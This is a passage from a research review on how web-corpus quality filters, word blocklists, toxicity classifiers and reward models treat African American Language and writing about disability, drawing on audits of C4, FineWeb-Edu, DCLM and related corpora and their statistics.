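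Regression can correct for differences in topic only as finely as the topics are measured. One of the 50 topics is "music, band, musical", which would cover both a jazz historian's essays and a wedding band's price list. If website owners in one region write more of the essays, the regression will attribute any difference in filter scores between essays and price lists to region. The correction can also remove too much. Lucy and colleagues grouped websites by the words on their "about" pages, and one cluster's most typical words are "like, love, time", which indicate a chatty style at least as much as a subject. Controlling for that cluster removes some of the effect of style that an auditor would want to find.

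A gap that remains after the correction may not come from style. Neither team's regression across groups of authors measures dialect, grammar or spelling, so a remaining regional difference could reflect names, translations or page layout. Matched pairs avoid this problem, but they don't measure how often such writing occurs on the web.

### How far the results apply to current filters

Both audits tested filters that predate FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. The results for rules and English identification carry over best, because developers still use the same tools. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), Hugging Face built FineWeb using the Gopher rules and a fastText English check with a threshold of 0.65. In AboutMe, a threshold of 0.68 removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, so FineWeb's check should remove slightly less than a tenth of a similar collection. FineWeb also drops pages on which at least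 67 percent of the lines are shorter than 30 characters, which would remove a good deal of poetry. Pages removed by these filters never reach FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

The classifiers have changed more. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a large web corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections, and compared what the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers select. Both classifiers increase the share of politics, health, science and history. The FineWeb-Edu classifier changes the mix of topics more, while the DCLM classifier keeps far more comment sections and creative writing. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small language model trained on both corpora, also describes DCLM as more conversational. A finding that older classifiers favored news or disfavored chatty writing may therefore hold for one of these filters but not the other.

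Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of each filter's benefit comes from topic and format alone. They trained a model on random pages drawn in the same proportions of topics and formats as the filter's selection. For FineWeb-Edu, the random pages gave 84 percent of the filter's improvement on nine tests. For DCLM, they gave only 35 percent, so most of its benefit depends on which pages it picks within each topic and format.

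The improvement on tests understates how much FineWeb-Edu's classifier changes the text. The model trained on its selection had a perplexity of 14.7 on held-out text, compared with 12.1 for a model trained on the unfiltered corpus and 12.9 for one trained on random pages with the same mix of topics and formats. Topic and format therefore explain only about 30 percent of the increase, and style could account for some of the rest. Wettig and colleagues mention that their categories miss misspellings and factual errors, but they did not measure either.

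Benchmarks may lead developers to choose more formal text. *Register Always Matters* (2025) trained small models on different registers, or kinds of writing. Training on opinion pieces improved benchmark results, but replacing opinion, description and instructions with online discussion or speech-like text made them worse. If dialect is more common in online discussion than in instructions, a filter tuned to these benchmarks would remove more dialect.

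In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) extended the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to more than 100 languages and kept the top tenth of pages in each. Their largest models scored 38.2 and 38.6 percent on a test of regional knowledge, compared with 38.0 percent for one trained without these classifiers, so filtering evidently did not reduce the models' regional knowledge. The study did not examine who wrote the pages, and a model can learn about Brazilian customs from pages that no Brazilian wrote, so the result does not show whether the filters excluded writers from particular regions.

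*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) labels pages in FineWeb and its multilingual successor by region, using only their web addresses. An auditor could now use these labels to count how many pages from each region were kept in FineWeb-Edu. But the labels cover only 26 percent of the 30.9 billion pages, and the team warns that they do not identify where an author lives. In a sample of pages whose code declared a region, even the most confident labels matched it only 41 percent of the time.

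Other audits test text about groups rather than text by them. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails (which screen a finished model's output) on sentences that mention people's gender or origin. The systems disproportionately flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters in particular affected mentions of men most.

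*Data Caricatures* (2025) ran 16 filters, including FineWeb-Edu's, on text in African American Language (AAL). It is the closest recent work has come to testing a modern quality filter on one group's own writing.

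## Counts of African American Language in released training corpora

Anyone can download an open corpus and estimate how many AAL pages remain after filtering. These corpora contain hundreds of millions of pages, too many to read, so researchers use a dialect classifier, which estimates a text's dialect from its words. All the counts below come from the same classifier, which often labels pages AAL when they contain none, so "labelled AAL" here means only that the classifier chose that label.

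### How the classifier works

*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* introduced the classifier. Its developers collected 59.2 million tweets sent in the United States in 2013 with their locations attached, then used census data to look up the racial makeup of the neighborhood each tweet came from. They used this data to train a statistical model, which learned four vocabularies associated with Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents. The model estimates what share of a new text's words came from each vocabulary. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses the share from the vocabulary associated with Black residents as the text's AAL score.

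The model ignores word order, so *she be working* barely changes the score. *Talmbout* ("talking about") raises it a lot because the word is 810 times as common in the AAL vocabulary as in the others. This matters less on Twitter, since people who use AAL spellings often use the grammar too. The developers found *be* before a verb, as in *I be tripping*, about 12 times as often in tweets by users with high AAL scores as in tweets by users with high white scores. But the share of tweets with AAL grammar peaked at scores between 0.7 and 0.8 and fell at higher scores.

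The method works only for groups that can be located on census maps, so it can't be used to count pages by dyslexic or autistic writers, who live in every neighborhood.

### The C4 blocklist

The first large count was done on C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google built from one month of Common Crawl to train its model T5. One of Google's filters deleted every page containing any entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words.

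Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and compared the two versions. The blocklist had removed 42 percent of the pages labelled AAL and 32 percent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those labelled white-aligned. The retention ratio for AAL relative to white-aligned English is therefore 0.62. In the finished corpus, 97.8 percent of pages had the white-aligned label and 0.07 percent had the AAL label. The Hispanic figure is less certain because the classifier's developers were unsure what its Hispanic vocabulary had captured and left it out of their analysis.

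The list contains slurs, including a form that many Black speakers use among themselves without offense, and a single match removes the whole page. Long pages are therefore more likely to be removed. The blocklist removed about 8 percent of C4's pages but 21 percent of its tokens, so the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. Length probably doesn't explain the gap for AAL, because in another web corpus, RedPajama-v2, pages with high AAL scores are shorter than mainstream ones.

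Much of what the blocklist removed was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Clusters of mostly sexual content held 31 percent of the pages, while other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. The team recommended that developers stop using blocklists.

In a second count, *Data Caricatures* found 447,032 pages labelled AAL in the version of C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 in the version with it, a loss of 37 percent. A separate tool that detects 17 grammatical constructions of AAL found that all of them were rarer after the blocklist. Leaving out *be*, as in *he running*, was the most frequent construction before the blocklist and became far less frequent after it. The blocklist has no entries for grammar, so pages with these constructions must have contained a listed word more often, and filtering by vocabulary also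 changed the mix of grammar in the corpus.

Developers still use word lists to filter training text. Gold and colleagues removed profane pages from their German corpus this way in 2026. It is hard to know how common this is. *What Are They Filtering Out?* surveyed 55 technical reports, and those on ten models or model families, including GPT-4 and Claude, did not mention any filtering of harmful text.

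### Twelve corpora compared

*Data Caricatures* ran the classifier on twelve corpora, eight in full and the four largest on a sample of 250 gigabytes each. It counted a page as AAL if AAL was the most likely of the four labels. The table gives results for nine of the corpora, and for C4 without its blocklist.

| Corpus | How developers selected the pages | Pages labelled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Little filtering | 0.18% |
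| RefinedWeb | Rules and blocked addresses | 0.12% |
| Dolma | Rules and a toxicity classifier | 0.12% |
| C4 without blocklist | Rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | Rules and the blocklist | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Rules | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Likeness to instructions and forum explanations | 0.01% |
| OpenWebText | Links that Reddit users had upvoted | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | Likeness to Wikipedia, for its web pages | 0.007% |
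| FineWeb-Edu | Educational value | 0.0009% |

The share of AAL in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 is 200 times that in FineWeb-Edu, and the three corpora whose developers used a quality classifier all have some of the lowest shares. This pattern would be expected if quality filters remove AAL.

But the corpora also started from different pages. OpenWebText has as small a share of AAL as DCLM-Baseline, even though its developers didn't run a quality classifier on it. They collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and that choice of source was enough to leave almost no AAL. FineWeb, which was filtered only with rules, has less than half the share of C4, even though C4 used the blocklist. The figure for RedPajama-v2 is also uncertain. Its margin of error is plus or minus 0.09 percentage points, and the published counts (684,099 labelled pages in a sample of 176 million)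 work out to 0.39 percent, not 0.18.

Two pairs of corpora allow a fairer comparison. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes DCLM-Baseline as RefinedWeb with duplicates removed and a quality classifier applied. The AAL share is 0.12 percent in RefinedWeb and 0.01 percent in DCLM-Baseline. In FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, the share is 0.0009 percent, about a thirtieth of FineWeb's 0.03 percent. A difference in source can't explain much of this second drop, so the classifier used to select FineWeb-Edu is very likely responsible.

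Subject matter probably explains a good part of the drop, so the drop alone does not show that the classifier reacted to dialect. Many of the pages labelled AAL are song lyrics or lists of rappers, which would score badly for educational value in any dialect. For a classifier that keeps a tenth of all pages to keep AAL pages at a thirtieth of the rate for other pages, the two groups' average scores would have to differ by about one and a half standard deviations, assuming their scores are equally spread. That gap is implausibly large for grammar and spelling alone to produce.

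The team compares these shares with the proportion of Americans who speak AAL, roughly a tenth. The gap is large, but AAL should not be expected to make up a tenth of the corpora, because many AAL speakers publish in mainstream English and the corpora contain pages from all over the world. Comparing the corpora with one another is more informative about filters than comparing them with the population.

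Seventeen percent of the pages labelled AAL appear in more than one corpus, so a developer who combines several corpora gets fewer distinct AAL pages than the sum of their counts.

### A direct test of 16 filters

To avoid differences between sources, *Data Caricatures* ran 16 filters on pages from a single corpus, RedPajama-v2. It compared two equally large sets of pages, one with AAL scores of at least 0.8 and the other with white-aligned scores of at least 0.8. The filters included the classifiers behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, a perplexity model trained on Wikipedia, language models that grade quality directly, and filters for English and for toxicity. The paper put all the filter scores on a common scale and compared the average for each set.

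Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL set a lower average score. Nine of the 16 differences were statistically significant.

Three filters favored the AAL set, and two of these are classifiers that use Wikipedia as their reference corpus. This is odd because Wikipedia is more formal than most of the web. Wikipedia has many articles on musicians and albums, so a page full of rappers' names may resemble the reference text, which could possibly explain the result. The team did not test this explanation. The result fits the AboutMe audit, in which a Wikipedia classifier slightly favored Asian websites, so a formal reference corpus evidently doesn't always lead to a penalty for every group.

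The test measured average scores, not how many pages each filter would remove, which depends on the cutoff. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an open corpus from Ai2, shows the effect of the cutoff on the corpus's English identifier. In a collection of English from nine countries, the identifier recognized every document as English at a cutoff of 0.5 but rejected some at stricter cutoffs. The collection covers national varieties of English, so the check does not establish how the identifier would classify AAL.

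The two sets were also not matched pairs. The mainstream pages were about 50 percent longer on average, and the team did not match the sets by subject.

A second experiment compared three kinds of AAL: 11,787 passages from recorded interviews, 50,000 tweets and the lyrics of 10,000 hip hop songs. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the interviews highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. A page's chances of passing a filter therefore depend heavily on the kind of AAL it contains. Interview transcripts have AAL grammar but few of the unusual spellings found in tweets and lyrics, so the filters may be reacting more to spelling and genre than to grammar. However, the experiment included no interviews in mainstream English, so it cannot show whether the filters would score AAL interviews below the same conversations in mainstream English.

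### How often the classifier is wrong

The team asked three native speakers of AAL, all trained in linguistics or language technology, to read a total of 1,054 texts that the classifier had picked out of C4 with or without its blocklist. They judged whether each text had any identifiable features of AAL. Their judgments agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

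| AAL score | Pages in C4 | Share with AAL features, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was wrong more often than right in every score band, and its error rate was highest in the top band. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. In other corpora, a page consisting mostly of rows of # signs scored 0.80 and a file of computer code scored 0.61. Other false matches were in a different language variety, such as Hawaiian Creole.

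The pattern makes sense for a tool that only counts words. A long post in AAL also contains hundreds of words that everyone uses, and these pull its score toward the middle. A track list that repeats *feat.* and *Lil'* has few such words to dilute its score. Pages like this would rarely have come up among tweets, which are short and mostly conversational.

The annotators' judgments, weighted by the number of pages in each score band, imply that about 42 percent of the pages with scores above 0.5 contain AAL. But only 60,204 of the 280,604 C4 pages labelled AAL scored that high, and the annotators did not check the rest. If 42 percent of those were also labelled correctly, C4 would have about 118,000 pages with AAL features, or 0.03 percent of the corpus instead of 0.07 percent.

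The classifier also misses AAL, and nobody has measured how often. It could easily give the white-aligned label to a page with AAL grammar in standard spelling. The true share of AAL might therefore be higher or lower than the published one. If the rate of misses differs between corpora, their ranking could also change.

These errors most weaken the test of 16 filters. The team used only pages with scores of at least 0.8, and in C4 the annotators found AAL features in just 30 percent of such pages. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" set contained no AAL, and the lower scores may partly reflect filters penalizing keyword lists, which is reasonable for a quality filter. The test is good evidence that filters disfavor the pages this classifier selects, but much weaker evidence that they disfavor AAL.

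The finding about the C4 blocklist is more reliable. Among the labelled pages that the annotators read, those the blocklist had removed contained AAL more often than those it had kept. The blocklist therefore probably removed a larger share of the pages that really contain AAL than of the false matches, which suggests that the true loss is greater than the measured 37 to 42 percent. Estimating it properly would require correcting for the classifier's errors.

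### What remains in C4

Some of the AAL that survived does not represent how AAL speakers usually write or talk. *Data Caricatures* searched the labelled pages for sequences of at least eight tokens that also occur in a large collection of hip hop lyrics. About 12 percent of the labelled pages in C4 had one, compared with nearly 15 percent in the version without the blocklist. The paper treats these figures as minimums because lyrics often appear online with changed spellings. However, eight tokens is only about a line of a song, and some matches may be common phrases. Lyrics are real AAL, but they are a performance, and a model that learned AAL mainly from lyrics would learn only a narrow range of it.

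The annotators also judged that 51 percent of the C4 texts with AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Of these, 70 percent did not seem to be written by a human. Others came from companies imitating AAL on social media, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below". Such judgments can be wrong. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, annotators rated 21 percent of texts by human AAL writers as unnatural or probably not human. Even allowing for such errors, much of the apparent AAL in C4 seems to be imitation or spam.

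The annotators judged 28.9 percent of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to generate, and 24.5 percent stereotypical or harmful to AAL speakers. Some of the inappropriate texts had got past the blocklist because the writer had replaced letters with asterisks or used a spelling such as *fuk*. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the annotators worked without detailed definitions and barely agreed on what was inappropriate (a kappa of 0.19). They agreed on stereotypes no more often than they would have by chance.

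Without the blocklist, the figures were 48.1 and 40.7 percent, so the list partly worked as intended. Dropping it would restore about 166,000 pages labelled AAL to C4, along with much of the everyday grammar that the list had made rarer. But it would also add more lyrics and more text that these three speakers of AAL did not want a model to imitate.

Loosening a filter can only restore text that the crawl collected. Of the three sources, the interviews are closest to everyday speech, and most filters scored them highest, but the web has few such transcripts. The team recommends that developers choose sources together with AAL speakers, and warns that collecting more text without the community's consent could expose people's private lives or spread the same caricatures more widely.

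## Tests of toxicity filters on dialect and on disability

To build a toxicity classifier, developers pay annotators to mark the online comments they consider toxic. The classifier learns which words and phrases predict those marks, then scores new text, usually from 0 to 1. If annotators often mark harmless African American Language (AAL) as offensive, the classifier will learn that AAL vocabulary predicts offense, and a filter built on it will remove harmless pages by AAL speakers.

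The research on disability tests whether classifiers penalize text that mentions a disability, regardless of who wrote it. It does not test how classifiers treat the writing style of autistic, dyslexic or Deaf people.

### Annotators and dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced the problem from annotators to classifiers. They examined two collections of annotated tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that many researchers had used to train hate speech classifiers. They estimated each tweet's dialect with the same word-counting classifier that later studies ran on web corpora. A tweet's AAL score had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one.

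The team then trained a toxicity classifier on each collection and counted its false positives, the tweets it put in a category that the annotators had not chosen for them.

| Training collection | Label wrongly given | AAL tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller | None (harmless) | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Larger | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger | None (harmless) | 4.2% | 30.5% |

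The classifiers erred in opposite directions for the two groups. The true rates for AAL could be worse, because the calculation treats the annotators' labels as correct. If an annotator marked a harmless AAL tweet as offensive and the classifier did too, the tweet does not count as an error.

A further test used tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey, rather than relying on estimates of dialect. The classifier trained on the smaller collection gave tweets by Black authors an average 20.0 percent probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5 percent for tweets by white authors. When the team instead grouped tweets by estimated dialect, the averages were 38.7 and 18.5 percent. This wider gap is to be expected if many Black authors tweet in mainstream English. Both comparisons depend on the assumption that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, which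 the team did not test.

Vocabulary accounts for some of the penalty. Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave *I saw him yesterday* a score of 6 percent and *I saw his ass yesterday* a score of 95 percent, although the two mean the same thing in AAL. Because the second sentence contains a word that is rude in mainstream English, the comparison does not show how Perspective would score a sentence without one, such as *she be working*. When the team left out tweets containing the form of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves, the correlation between AAL and "hateful" in the larger collection fell from 0.14 to 0.05, but the correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, so that word alone does not explain the whole pattern.

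Sap and colleagues also tested whether information about dialect or race would change how annotators judged AAL. Three separate groups of crowd workers rated 1,351 tweets. One group of 110 saw only the tweet, a group of 143 also saw its estimated dialect, and a group of 81 saw a note on the author's likely race.

| What the workers saw | AAL tweets rated offensive to anyone | AAL tweets rated offensive to the worker |
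|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the drops are statistically significant except the one from 26.9 to 23.2 percent. However, the instructions for the second and third groups also explained that certain words, including the n-word and the suffix *-ass*, are usually harmless when Black speakers use them. Some workers may have followed this advice or, as the paper notes, wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white, and the experiment had no panel of AAL speakers to establish which ratings were right. The experiment does show that a label can depend on what the annotator knows about the author, and a classifier trained on those labels cannot recover that information.

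### Recent moderation models

Jigsaw is retiring Perspective, and platforms are replacing it with language models that apply a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four of these moderation models, four general-purpose language models and Perspective on 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group also use among themselves with affection or pride. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post.

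The models agreed poorly with the community's majority view, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. On the n-word, almost every model did worse than chance. WildGuard, a moderation model from Ai2, flagged every reclaimed use of the three slurs as harmful.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Ai2 designed WildGuard to screen conversations with chatbots, not freestanding posts. The annotators also had more information, because they were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the community, while WildGuard received only the text. Much the same information changed the ratings in Sap and colleagues' experiment.

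Adding an explanation to the policy helped some models but did not make them much better at distinguishing reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. When Chance and Chang stated in the policy for Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, the model's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It wrongly flagged fewer reclaimed posts, at the risk of missing more abuse.

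Commercial services have similar problems. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw in 2024. The services too often flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech. Error rates also varied with the kind of text. Jigsaw's Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of harmless statements in a partly machine-written dataset, but 42.3 percent in a set of short, human-written posts. A developer therefore can't assume that a low error rate on one dataset will carry over to web pages.

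These two studies concern slurs and mentions of groups, not dialect grammar. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) came closer to testing grammar in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*. They used software to convert English statements into ten dialects and asked three small language models to rate the toxicity of each version. On average, the models' accuracy differed by only 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points between the dialect versions and the standard version.

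This is evidence against a large penalty for grammar, though not strong evidence. Accuracy can stay the same while scores rise if a model wrongly flags more harmless statements in dialect but also catches more of the toxic ones. The models also matched the human ratings only about 49 percent of the time across all the languages in the study. Because the software follows grammatical rules, the converted statements contain few of the words that seem to have caused the errors on real AAL tweets.

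### The template test

Researchers use a template test to find out whether a classifier penalizes mentions of disability. They write a sentence with a gap, such as *My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden*, fill the gap with different words and compare the toxicity scores. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, a higher score for *deaf* than for *tall* must come from the word itself. Matched pairs work in a similar way, but they change the style of the text instead of its meaning.

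Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, gave these examples of scores from Perspective:

| Words completing *I am ...* | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| a tall person | 0.03 |
| a person | 0.08 |
| a blind person | 0.39 |
| a deaf person | 0.44 |
| a person with mental illness | 0.62 |

None of these five sentences is toxic. A filter with a cutoff of 0.5 would remove only the one about mental illness, and a filter with a cutoff of 0.8 would remove none of them.

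The effect was much smaller in ordinary sentences. The team took 1,000 sentences from Reddit that contained *he* or *she* and replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for disabled people. Phrases that guidelines recommend, such as *a person with dyslexia*, raised the score by an average of 0.007. Phrases that the guidelines advise against, such as *a slow learner*, raised it by 0.057. Some of the increase for discouraged phrases may be justified, since they include insults such as *an insane person*. Some categories of disability had larger increases than average, even with recommended phrases.

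The training data is a likely cause. Hutchinson and colleagues examined comments that Jigsaw had released for training toxicity classifiers. Annotators had labelled as toxic 21 percent of the comments that mentioned mental illness, compared with 8 percent of all comments. Comments about mental illness also mentioned guns, homelessness and drugs unusually often. A classifier trained on such comments could treat the words *mental illness* as a sign of toxicity, even when a person is only describing a diagnosis.

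In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) tested more models and compared everyday terms for disability with clinical ones. They took posts about disability from Reddit and Twitter, replaced the words *disability* and *disabled* with other terms, and scored the results with two versions of Toxic-BERT, an open toxicity classifier. The newer version was trained on data from a competition to reduce unintended bias.

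| Terms inserted | Average toxicity, original version | Average toxicity, newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday: autistic, deaf, blind, physically or mentally handicapped | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Clinical: autism spectrum disorder, hearing loss and others | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| No disability: neurotypical, non-disabled and others | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Common adjectives: good, new and others | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The everyday terms greatly raised the scores, while the clinical ones made little difference. Many autistic and Deaf people prefer to call themselves *autistic* and *Deaf*, so the higher scores may penalize the words they would choose. However, the paper averages the scores for each group of terms, and *mentally handicapped*, which many people now find offensive, may account for much of the increase. The effect was again smaller in simple sentences. In ten templates, including the one about the butterfly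 garden, everyday terms raised the two versions' scores by only 0.06 and 0.10.

Venkit and colleagues also tested four sentiment models, which estimate whether a text is positive or negative. TextBlob scored *My neighbour is a tall person* at 0 and *My neighbour is a blind person* at −0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1. Clinical terms lowered the scores of another model, VADER, the most, by 0.25 on average. VADER relies on a list of words with positive or negative ratings, so *disorder* and *loss* may lower a score by themselves. These models are not toxicity filters, but the results show that tools differ in which wording they penalize.

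All these template results concern writing about disability. The penalty also falls on disabled people describing their own lives. A student who posts *I am a deaf student*, for example, could get a higher toxicity score for it. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that disabled people are more likely to discuss disability. The tests do not measure whether a writer's style affects the score. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis and Toxicity Detection Models* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021), an earlier version of the Venkit study, mentions that autistic people may express emotions differently in writing and that software could misread them, but its experiments also changed only the words for disability.

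In interviews for *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of moderation tools, some disabled people worried that AI filters would hide harmless comments about disability, including comments that use reclaimed words such as *cripple*.

### Hostile comments that classifiers miss

A classifier that reacts to particular words can also miss hostility that doesn't use them. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 175 ableist comments (comments that demean disabled people) and 25 that were not ableist. They had 130 disabled people rate the comments for toxicity on a ten-point scale and compared the ratings with scores from three toxicity classifiers.

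The disabled raters gave the ableist comments an average of 7.07. The paper reports an average of 2.46 for the classifiers, but its table lists higher figures, from 3.34 for Perspective to 4.03 for OpenAI's classifier. Both sets of figures are well below the raters' average. Sixty people without disabilities gave the comments an average of 6.01, so the ratings here also depend on who gives them, but the two groups of people differ much less from each other than from the classifiers.

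Another reason the size of the gap is uncertain is that Perspective's score runs from 0 to 1 and does not translate directly into a rating out of ten. Comparing how the comments were ranked avoids this problem and also shows limited agreement. The rank correlation with the disabled raters was 0.36 for Perspective and 0.57 for OpenAI's classifier, where 1 would mean the same order.

About two thirds of the ableist comments were hostile or patronizing without being openly abusive. Language models did better than the classifiers, with average toxicity ratings between 5.32 and 6.91, but they still missed some of the subtle comments. Disabled people rated *You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart* at 9.67, while GPT-4 rated it at 3.80. The team found many of its examples by searching for posts calling out ableism, so the set probably contains a larger share of subtle cases than a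 random sample of abuse would.

The classifiers did not overrate the 25 harmless comments, which seems to conflict with the template tests. But some of those comments were unrelated to disability, and 25 is too few to detect a modest penalty. Language models did overrate harmless comments when asked to rate ableism instead of toxicity. In one comment, the writer explained that a certain word is a slur against people with dwarfism. Disabled people rated the comment 1.33 for ableism, while Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0, apparently because it contained the slur.

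Hartmann and colleagues also found that most commercial services often missed hate speech against disabled people, though results varied widely. On one dataset, OpenAI's service scored 0.93 at separating toxic from harmless statements about this group, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Google's scored 0.41, which is worse than chance. A filter could therefore remove a deaf student's introduction from a training corpus but keep an insulting remark about deaf people, and a filter using a different classifier might do the opposite.

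### What the filters remove from web text

Developers do not always use moderation services to filter training data. *What Are They Filtering Out?*, the survey of 55 technical reports, sorted the methods for keeping harmful text out of training data into eight types, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, blocked web addresses and human review. It then tested seven filters on English pages from a 2024 web crawl. It counted mentions of real people who have entries in Wikidata, a public database, and grouped those people by gender and origin, but it did not identify who wrote the pages. "Post-colonial" in the table covers people from formerly colonized countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

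| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
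| Quality classifier, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The percentages are the share of each group's mentions that a filter removed. The word lists and toxicity classifiers all removed mentions of women at the highest rate, but the differences are small in absolute terms. Even with C4's word list, mentions of Western women were kept at 0.98 times the rate for Western men. The loss would be greater in C4 itself, because Google deleted the whole page when it found a listed word, while the test removed single sentences. Subject matter explains part of the gap. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, so some of the removals were what the filters' developers intended.

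The benefit is harder to measure because the study had no independent count of harmful sentences. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155 and Perspective only 459. Profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. The kind of text that counts as harmful therefore depends on the tool, and each tool leaves in much that another would remove.

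Quality classifiers did not work as a substitute for toxicity filters, because they were more likely to keep sentences that those filters had flagged than other sentences. The classifier based on Wikipedia kept 85 percent of all sentences and at least 90 percent of those that a toxicity filter had flagged. The one based on OpenWebText kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69 percent of the flagged ones. Both classifiers removed far more text than the toxicity filters did.

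Developers filter for toxicity because a language model learns to imitate its training text. In its report on the Gemma models, Google describes the aim as reducing "the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances", and in its Gemini report it describes removing harmful content according to company policy. The corpora are too large for people to read, so developers need an automatic method. People targeted by abuse also have an interest in its removal. For example, the AAL speakers who reviewed texts from C4 found many that they did not want a model to generate.

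The figures in the table partly support the developers' case, because a toxicity classifier with a high cutoff removes less than 1 percent of the mentions of any group. They do not measure how much of the removed text is harmless AAL or writing by disabled people. The C4 blocklist shows that a filter can remove little text overall and still remove a large share from one group. Dolma's developers did check their toxicity classifier on several English dialects, which the survey describes as a notable exception.

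Developers can also mark toxic text instead of removing it. According to the survey, Meta's team did this with the data for Llama 3 and used the marks at a later stage of development.

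## Paired tests of reward models and model judges

Reward models are used after the pretraining data has been filtered, and their scores can still change how a language model writes. Researchers test them for a dialect penalty by scoring the same text in mainstream American English and in AAL. Unlike the corpus counts, these matched pairs hold the topic fixed. The results depend heavily on how the AAL version was made.

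### How preferences become a score

Many reward models learn their scores from annotators' choices between two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that answer A beats answer B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to annotators' choices.

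Suppose a reward model scores two equally good explanations of how to fry catfish, giving the mainstream version 1.4 and the AAL version 0.9. The gap of 0.5 gives the mainstream version a 62 percent chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.2 would give it a 55 percent chance, and a gap of 2 would give it 88 percent. Training uses the same formula in reverse, so if annotators pick the mainstream version of equally good answers 55 times in 100, the reward model learns a gap of about 0.2, even if nobody mentioned dialect.

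Choosing only the highest-scoring answers can turn a small difference in average scores into a larger difference in which answers are used for training. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, used a common method in which a language model writes 64 answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They also trained a language model on answers picked this way. Suppose half of the 64 answers are in AAL, scores in each half have a standard deviation of 1, and the AAL average is 0.5 lower. After one round of picking, only about 23 percent of the training answers would be in AAL, down from half of those the model wrote.

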